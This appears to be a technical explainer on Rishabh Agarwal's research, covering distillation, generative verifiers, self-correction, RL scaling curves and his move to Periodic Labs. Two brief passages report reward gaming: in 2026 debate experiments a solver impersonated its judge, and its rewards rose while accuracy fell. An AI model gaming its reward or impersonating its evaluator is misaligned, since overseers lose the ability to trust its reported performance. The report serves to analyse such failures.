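L = (1 − λ) E_fixed[D(p_T ‖ p_S)] + λ E_student[D(p_T ‖ p_S)]

Here p_T and p_S are the next-token probabilities of the teacher and the student, and D measures the difference between them, averaged over the positions in a text. The first expectation is over texts from the fixed dataset, and the second is over texts that the student has just written. The on-policy fraction λ sets the balance between them. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary distillation, and setting it to 1 uses only the student's own texts. Training does not differentiate through the sampling that produced the student's texts, which makes it more stable.

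GKD also allows different choices of D. The standard one is the forward KL divergence, the sum of p_T log(p_T / p_S) over all tokens. The reverse KL swaps the two models and sums p_S log(p_S / p_T). Suppose a teacher gives a probability of 0.495 to each of two good tokens and 0.01 to a bad one. One student gives 0.98 to a single good token and 0.01 to each of the others. A second student gives 0.34 and 0.33 to the good tokens and 0.33 to the bad one. Lower divergence is better, and forward KL is much lower for the second student (0.35 against 1.59) because the first gives very little probability to one of the teacher's likely tokens. Reverse KL is lower for the first student (0.63 against 0.89), since the second picks the bad token a third of the time and the teacher rarely does. A small student that cannot match the teacher everywhere therefore has to trade off variety against reliability.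 A third option, the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, falls between the two.

The experiments used T5 models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 million to 800 million. Averaged over student sizes, on-policy GKD improved the students 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did on summarising news articles, 1.7 times as much on English–German translation, and 1.9 times as much on GSM8K. On summarisation, it did better with 5% of the articles and no human summaries than ordinary distillation did with the whole dataset. The best divergence varied by task. Reverse KL was much better for following general instructions, forward KL did well on maths, and the intermediate kind was best for translation.

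GKD requires a student that already writes well enough for the teacher's feedback to be useful. On GSM8K, having the student write its own solutions also roughly doubled the computation needed for training. Agarwal and colleagues argue that serving a model to users usually costs more than fine-tuning it. They also combined GKD with RL, using a reward for summaries that follow from the article, and the small student's summaries became more factually consistent than the teacher's. *DistillSpec*, which Agarwal also co-wrote, uses distillation to train a small drafting model to better predict a large model's text, which speeds up the large model's output.

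On-policy distillation has remained in use since the T5 models. Google used GKD in the post-training of Gemma 2, its 2024 family of open-weight models, and by 2026 researchers were studying the technique itself. Much of this work is about its limits. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) examine where it helps and where it hurts in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, and *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) studies how learning proceeds during training. Other work covers self-distillation, where the teacher is no larger than the student. Agarwal's team had tried this in 2023 with a teacher that scored 20.5% on GSM8K, and the student scored higher. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) examines whether such a teacher is useful because it has seen the solution or because the extra context changes how it behaves.

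### Learning to check from wrong answers

A program can mark solutions to Tim's problem during training because somebody has recorded the answer. A new problem has no recorded answer, so in best-of-N sampling, the model writes many solutions and a trained verifier picks the best one.

Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), with Agarwal as last author, pointed out in *V-STaR* that methods like ReST-EM throw away just the material that a verifier needs. V-STaR trains its solution writer on correct solutions, as before, but it also pairs each correct solution with incorrect ones to the same problem, such as a 34 with a 42. It then trains a verifier on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for making a model assign more probability to the preferred text in each pair. The loss for a pair is

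−log σ(s(correct) − s(incorrect)), with s(y) = β log(V(y | x) / G(y | x))

where V is the verifier's probability of writing the solution, G is the probability under a fixed reference model, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far V may move from G. After three rounds with Llama 2 models, V-STaR was 6 to 17 points more accurate than earlier methods on maths and 4 to 12 points more accurate on code. Part of this comes from having 64 attempts to choose from, since the self-training baselines answered only once. But V-STaR also beat majority voting, which takes the most common final answer from the same number of attempts.

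The DPO verifier soon became worse at solving problems itself, and it never writes anything when it checks a solution. *Generative Verifiers*, by Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), addresses both points by treating verification as ordinary text prediction. Agarwal conceived the project with Aviral Kumar and hosted Lunjun Zhang as a student researcher. The verifier reads a problem x and a solution y, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability that its next token is "Yes":

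r(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y)

In the more powerful version, the verifier first writes out a check, v, and the score depends on this too. Since a single check may contain mistakes, the verifier writes K of them, usually 32, and averages the results:

r(x, y) = (1/K) Σ p(Yes | x, y, v_i)

To get training data, the researchers had Gemini 1.0 Pro write checks of solutions to GSM8K problems, with a correct solution to compare against, and kept the checks that reached the right verdict. The correct solution matters because a careless check reaches the right verdict about half the time by luck. They also trained the verifier to write correct solutions itself. This generally improved its checking, but too much of this training made its checking worse.

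Tim's problem is one of the paper's examples. A conventional verifier, which outputs only a score, gave the $42 solution 0.999. The generative verifier wrote that the bundle should cost $16 and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

Using a 9-billion-parameter generative verifier to choose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions raised accuracy on the GSM8K test from 73% to 93.4%. The same verifier, with no training beyond school maths, raised accuracy on the much harder MATH problems from 28% to 44.6%. It matched the conventional verifier's best-of-32 result with 6.4 times fewer solutions. The written check seems to account for most of the difference, because the version that answers "Yes" or "No" immediately was about as good as a conventional verifier or slightly better.

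Part of these gains comes from using any verifier at all. On college maths questions, a single attempt scored 47.6%, the conventional verifier raised this to 53%, and the generative one to 56.1%. On elementary maths the figures were 80.1%, 90.6% and 91.1%, so the generative verifier's written checks added only half a point over the conventional verifier. A good GSM8K score can also be misleading. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Agarwal and four co-authors found differences in reasoning, especially among smaller and cheaper models, that standard maths benchmarks don't show.

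### Is the checking worth the cost?

Zhang and colleagues compared verifiers with majority voting at equal numbers of solutions, which leaves out the cost of the checks. Two of the paper's own authors, Arian Hosseini and Hritik Bansal, helped to correct this in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, by Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025). Their checks were about twice as long as a solution. With S solutions and V checks of each, the total cost, measured in solutions, is

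C = S(1 + 2V)

Generating four solutions and checking each 32 times therefore takes as much computation as generating 4 × 65 = 260 solutions, and a majority vote over 260 solutions is a strong alternative. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, the generative verifier needed 8 times as much computation as majority voting to match its accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat majority voting's best result by 3.8%. The pattern held for larger models and for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, although QwQ-32B needed only 4 times as much computation to match majority voting.

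This is a strong objection to using generative verifiers when computation is limited, but a weaker one on hard problems. Majority voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. On the AIME 2024 competition, the verifier almost doubled the accuracy of majority voting, though it used 256 times as much computation. Voting also fails when the right answer is rare among the samples, and it cannot be applied directly to code, because two correct programs seldom match. Singhi and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less computation than an untrained one to reach the same accuracy, so better verifiers may be worth using even when less computation is available. They recommend increasing the number of solutions faster than the number of checks. Their fitted curves imply that ten times as much computation should go toward about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5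 times as many checks of each.

Later work has pursued both conventional verifiers and ones that write out their checks. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) argues for conventional verifiers when computation is limited, because they score a solution in a single pass and leave more computation for writing solutions. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) extends written checks to every step of a solution. Its verifiers, trained on 8,000 step labels, beat conventional ones trained on about a hundred times as many by up to 8 points on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors. This addresses the concern about how much training data such verifiers need, but they still take more computation to run.

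Agarwal and Hosseini followed up with *Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025), which uses one model as both solver and verifier. The idea suits RL, which already produces many right and wrong solutions for the verifier to learn from. Agarwal also worked on inference-aware fine-tuning, which trains a model to do well when a scorer picks the best of its N answers.

Generative verifiers have also been used to provide rewards. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses a verifier's confidence as the reward for RL in subjects where a simple rule cannot compare an answer with the reference. This puts the verifier under much more optimization pressure than choosing among 32 finished solutions does. In the 2026 debate experiments, the same kind of pressure led the solver to impersonate its judge.

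### Correcting mistakes and rewarding steps

A model might also review its own $42 answer and fix it without outside help, but models in 2024 were bad at this. When Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to review its answers to MATH problems, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, because it changed far more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* shows that imitating examples of successful corrections barely helps. The model learns to correct the mistakes in the examples, which differ from the ones it makes after training, or it learns to give its best answer first and then change almost nothing. Their method, SCoRe, uses RL in two stages to avoid these problems. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and keeps the first attempt close to the original model's, so that there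 is still something to correct. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus proportional to the second reward minus the first, so the model gets extra reward for correcting a wrong answer and a penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one. After this training, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. Most of the improvement in self-correction over the original model came from leaving right answers alone. The share of all problems on which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

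*Rewarding Progress*, by Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), including Agarwal, gives each step of a solution a reward equal to the change it makes in the chance of reaching the right answer. If working out that the two services cost $20 together raises that chance from 0.2 to 0.4, the step earns 0.2, while restating the question earns nothing. A separate model, the prover, estimates these chances by trying to finish the solution from each point. It should be neither too weak nor too strong. If the prover gets four tries and needs only one to work, the step raises its chance of success from 0.59 to 0.87. With 32 tries, the prover is so strong that both chances are almost 1, and the step earns almost nothing. A weaker prover can be the better choice, as when a 9-billion-parameter model gave a 27-billion-parameter one more useful rewards than the larger model gave itself. In RL, adding these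 step rewards to the final-answer reward raised accuracy by more than 7 points over the final-answer reward alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy.

Reasoning models make it harder to find a suitable prover. In preliminary experiments for *Athena* (2025), researchers had a small version of DeepSeek-R1 complete partial solutions so that they could label each step automatically. The model recovered from so many mistakes that more than 98% of the steps were labeled correct.

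## Scaling reinforcement learning and Agarwal's public statements

Most of the comparisons so far come from fairly short training runs, but developers of reasoning models now use far more RL. DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for its R1-Zero model, and OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. Few laboratories can try every idea at that scale, so they need a way to predict the result of a long run from a short one. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried to provide such a method in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Agarwal, the last of the nine authors, did the work at Meta.

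### A learning curve with a ceiling

Suppose a model's pass rate on a set of problems is R0 before RL begins. The team models its pass rate after C GPU-hours of training as

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

The asymptote A is the pass rate the curve approaches as compute grows, so A − R0 is the most that training can add. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half that gain, and the exponent B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

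An invented example shows why it helps to separate the ceiling from the speed. Two training recipes both start at R0 = 0.20 and have B = 1. Recipe P has A = 0.52 and C_mid = 500 GPU-hours, while recipe Q has A = 0.61 and C_mid = 2,000. After 2,000 GPU-hours their pass rates are

P: 0.20 + 0.32 / (1 + 500/2,000) = 0.456

Q: 0.20 + 0.41 / (1 + 2,000/2,000) = 0.405

After 32,000 GPU-hours, P reaches only 0.515 and Q reaches 0.586. The curves cross at about 4,800 GPU-hours, so anyone who compares scores before then will pick the wrong recipe for a long run. Khatri and colleagues wrote in their slides for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, "Cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer!" They propose fitting the curve to each short run and comparing the values of A.

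Researchers usually describe pre-training with a power law, which here would be R(C) = A − D / C^B, with D a constant. The power law and the sigmoid are nearly identical once C is much larger than C_mid, but they give different predictions when fitted to earlier data. When fitted to the first half of the team's longest run, excluding the first 1,500 GPU-hours, the power law predicted an eventual pass rate of 1.0. It predicted 0.74 when the first 5,000 were excluded instead. The sigmoid predicted 0.645 both times, and the run leveled off at around 0.65.

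### The experiments

The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. For most of it, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems whose final answers a program could check. Each update used 48 problems with 16 solutions each. Every 100 updates, the team measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts each.

A correct solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1. The model learns from each solution's "advantage", which is its reward minus the average reward for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the average is −0.5, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one has −0.5. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

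The team first changed one design choice at a time in a baseline recipe, using 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per run. They then combined the best choices into a recipe they call ScaleRL. To check that each choice still mattered, they ran leave-one-out experiments of 16,000 GPU-hours, each returning one choice to its baseline setting. Finally, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. All of ScaleRL's parts come from earlier work.

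Overlong solutions were a recurring problem. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its solutions were hitting the length limit. When a model thinks for too long, ScaleRL interrupts it with a message that time is up and asks for a final answer. For over 90% of the 8-billion-parameter model's training, fewer than 5% of its solutions hit the limit.

### Asynchronous training

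RL for a language model alternates between generating solutions and training on them. In these experiments, 64 of the 80 GPUs generated solutions and the other 16 trained the model. If the two groups run one after the other, most of the hardware sits idle while the longest solution finishes. Asynchronous training runs them at the same time, but the model has changed by the time a solution reaches the trainer, so the data is slightly off-policy. Agarwal had worked on asynchronous training before in *Asynchronous RLHF*, which ML Anthology lists under ICLR 2025. Its first author is Michael Noukhovitch, one of Agarwal's mentees.

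In a common version, the generators write enough solutions for eight updates and the trainer then makes all eight, so the last update uses solutions from a model that is seven updates old. ScaleRL uses a newer method, PipelineRL, in which the generators run continuously and switch to new weights as soon as the trainer produces them, even halfway through a solution. The trainer waits if it gets eight updates ahead. PipelineRL reached about the same ceiling with considerably less compute, because it leaves less hardware idle and keeps the solutions closer to on-policy.

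The remaining mismatch still needs a correction. Importance sampling weights each token by the ratio

ρ = (probability under the current model) / (probability under the model that wrote it)

If a token's probability was 0.10 when the model wrote it and is now 0.15, the ratio ρ is 1.5. Very large ratios would make training erratic, so every algorithm limits them somehow. DAPO, a popular one, ignores a token from a better-than-average solution once its ratio passes a threshold. The team's version set the threshold at 1.26, so the model would learn nothing from this token. CISPO, the loss function in ScaleRL, keeps the token and caps only its weight. Caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave similar results, but moving DAPO's threshold changed the fitted ceiling.

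Even with identical weights, the two groups of GPUs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because they run different software. These errors directly affect ρ. ScaleRL reduces them by computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision (FP32) on both groups.

### Which choices raised the ceiling

In the first round of experiments, the precision fix raised the fitted asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61, and replacing DAPO with CISPO also raised it by a large margin. Khatri and colleagues conclude that other choices, including how to average the loss over tokens, how to scale the advantages, and which problems to repeat, mainly affect efficiency.

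In the same round, the asymptote also rose when the team stopped repeating problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. According to the main text, PipelineRL and the older asynchronous method reach similar asymptotes, but according to an appendix, the choice between them affects the asymptote too.

In the leave-one-out runs, the asymptote stayed within the margin of error whichever choice the team reversed, including the precision fix and CISPO. The runs differed in efficiency, with an exponent B of 2.01 for CISPO and 1.77 for DAPO. The precision fix therefore produced the jump from 0.52 to 0.61 on a fragile baseline, but it adds little to a recipe that is already stable. Perhaps several of the choices protect against the same instabilities, so that removing any one of them does little harm. Khatri and colleagues keep them all as a precaution, and they have some evidence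 for doing so, since the precision fix helped again when they used ScaleRL on a larger model, Llama 4 Scout.

The margin of error is 0.02, based on three runs of ScaleRL whose asymptotes varied by at most 0.015. Three runs is a small sample, and the paper's last author had warned in 2021 about drawing conclusions from a handful of runs, but the small number is understandable because each run took 16,000 GPU-hours. The first-round fits look less reliable, because after the team discarded the first 1,500 GPU-hours, a 4,000 GPU-hour run had only about 17 measurements left to determine three parameters.

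Simply making things bigger had a more dependable effect on the ceiling:

| Run | A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Longer solutions (32,000-token limit) | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Longer solutions and larger batches behave like recipe Q in the invented example. With them, the model improves more slowly at first, with C_mid more than four times as high, but later overtakes the model trained with standard settings. The larger model showed no such slowdown by this measure, and it passed the smaller one's best performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

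### How much the forecast proves

For the 100,000-hour run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the later measurements followed it closely. This was an easier test than it sounds. With the fitted values in the table's third row, the model had made

1 / (1 + (10,909 / 50,000)^1.70) ≈ 93%

of its eventual gain by the halfway point, and the same formula gives about 98% at the end. Even if the model had started from a pass rate of zero, the second half could add only about three percentage points. The forecast was still worth making, since the power law got it badly wrong. But predicting the last few points of a curve that is already flattening is much easier than predicting a ceiling from a run that has barely begun, which is what a small laboratory would want.

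The curve also describes one model learning from one set of problems. A is not a limit on what RL can do, and the table shows that changing the batch size is enough to move it. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work the search for a law that predicts A from the model's size, its pre-training or the amount of RL data. They did train one model on maths and code together, and its performance on each subject followed a separate sigmoid.

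The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, which makes the curves smooth but less informative about performance on other problems. Longer training also raised scores on AIME 2024, a separate maths competition. With small batches, though, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising, so the fitted curve alone would not have shown the stall.

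The most important condition for oversight is that a program could check the answers. Where a model supplies the reward, a smooth curve might predict the reward but not the accuracy. In the 2026 debate experiments, when the solver trained without a critic, its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. A sigmoid could have predicted those rewards well without showing the fall in accuracy.

### How to divide a fixed budget

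A forecast of where a recipe will level off doesn't tell a developer how to spend the compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this with about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured compute by the number of solutions the model writes:

C = B_p × n × M

Here B_p is the number of problems in a batch, n is the number of solutions to each problem, and M is the number of updates. With 32 problems in a batch, a budget of 819,200 solutions allows 400 updates at 64 solutions per problem, or 50 updates at 512.

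When n, the number of solutions per problem, was small, the models improved quickly and then stalled. The best value of n rose with the budget, then levelled off. Cheng and colleagues tried values up to 2,048 and found no improvement over 512. Khatri's team had reported that n made little difference, but they had tested only values from 8 to 32, with the total batch size fixed. The two results are compatible, since the benefit of a large n appears mostly at values Khatri's team did not try.

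The reason for the benefit depended on the difficulty of the problems. On easy problems, which the original model solved 30% to 60% of the time, more solutions mainly made the model more consistent. On hard problems, which it solved at most about 6% of the time, they helped it find rare correct solutions to learn from. The best n also levelled off sooner on hard problems. Penalties that keep a model's output varied and close to the original model's helped on easy problems but destabilised training on hard ones. A curve or training recipe fitted to one mix of problems may therefore be a poor guide to another.

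### Leaving Meta

Agarwal announced his departure from Meta in an August 2025 post on X, which New India Abroad quotes. He called it a tough decision not to continue with the company's new superintelligence lab, given its talent and computing power, but said that after seven and a half years at Google and Meta he "felt the pull to take on a different kind of risk".

Agarwal described his work at Meta as post-training for "thinking" models, including scaling RL and refining distillation, according to The Tatva's *Rishabh Agarwal quits Meta after 5 months, leaves million dollar job*. LatestLY's *Ex-Google AI Researcher Rishabh Agarwal Leaves Meta Superintelligence TBD Lab* reports that he also mentioned bringing a dense model close to the performance of DeepSeek-R1. The article gives the model's size as "8GB", presumably meaning 8 billion parameters.

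Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had urged Agarwal to join the new lab, arguing that in a fast-changing world the biggest risk is not taking any risk, as OODA Loop recounts. Agarwal found the pitch compelling but cited the same advice as his reason for leaving, according to Asianet Newsable's *Hired at Million-Dollar Salary, AI Researcher Rishabh Agarwal Exits Meta's Superintelligence Team*.

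### Experiments as the reward

Periodic Labs is building automated laboratories to test hypotheses generated by AI, a plan that its co-founders Liam Fedus and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk discuss in The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*. Agarwal (2026) gives the fullest account of his own thinking about the plan in an ICLR workshop talk, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning*. He calls accelerating science the most valuable use of AI, and contrasts Periodic's approach with training models on maths and code and hoping that science will eventually benefit. In his view, reasoning is necessary for discovery but not sufficient, because somebody has to test the ideas. Physical experiments are slow, so a company that wants an AI scientist needs laboratories that can keep up with it.

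Periodic started with a narrower task, identifying what an experiment has produced. When a robot makes a new material, a machine directs X-rays at it and records the pattern of peaks its crystals produce. Expert crystallographers usually work out by hand which crystalline phases are present. At Periodic, a language model proposes the phases, and a physics-based fitting procedure tests whether they would explain the pattern. Agarwal calls this task weakly verifiable. Peaks from different phases can overlap and the instrument adds noise, so a good fit supports an answer without proving it. The reward is less certain than an answer key for maths problems, but it depends on a physical measurement rather than on whether an argument sounds convincing.

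According to Agarwal, performance on this task rose with RL compute along a curve similar to those in maths and code. Before training, the best of several attempts was right about 63% of the time. During training, the model's average score rose to that level, and the score for the best of several attempts rose too. He concludes that RL taught the model to solve problems it previously could not solve at all and made it more reliable on those it could.

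This question is much debated, and the evidence supports a slightly weaker claim. A problem that the original model would solve once in 10,000 attempts looks impossible if the model gets only a few dozen. RL could raise the best-of-N score by making such rare solutions common, without adding anything wholly new. Agarwal's slides are worded more carefully than his spoken remarks, and refer to "effective coverage" of correct solutions under repeated sampling. The distinction may not matter much to a laboratory, since a solution that turns up once in 10,000 attempts is of little practical use.

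Most of the talk is about engineering. Agarwal thinks the core RL algorithm is simple and the hard part is running it reliably on models with more than a trillion parameters. The mismatch between generation and training software is worse for these models because many of them are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. If the two programs send the same token to different experts, its probability can change a lot. Periodic records the router's choices during generation and repeats them in training, which makes training more stable but adds to its cost. Periodic also leaves out the tokens with the largest remaining mismatch, usually fewer than 0.02% of them. One mismatch came from a bug in Nvidia's software that made two versions of the same attention calculation give different outputs.

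Agarwal advises choosing the simplest algorithm that works, because every extra setting must be tuned. This fits the leave-one-out results, in which no single choice changed the final score much once the whole recipe was stable.

Agarwal expects delayed feedback to be a major problem for RL in science. A program can check a maths answer almost instantly, but results from a simulation or a physical experiment take far longer, and the model keeps changing in the meantime. He therefore wants asynchronous training that works with very old samples. ScaleRL limited the lag to eight updates, so its results are weak evidence about much longer lags.

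Agarwal does not appear to have made any public statement about AI risk, governance or the merits of debate as a method of oversight.
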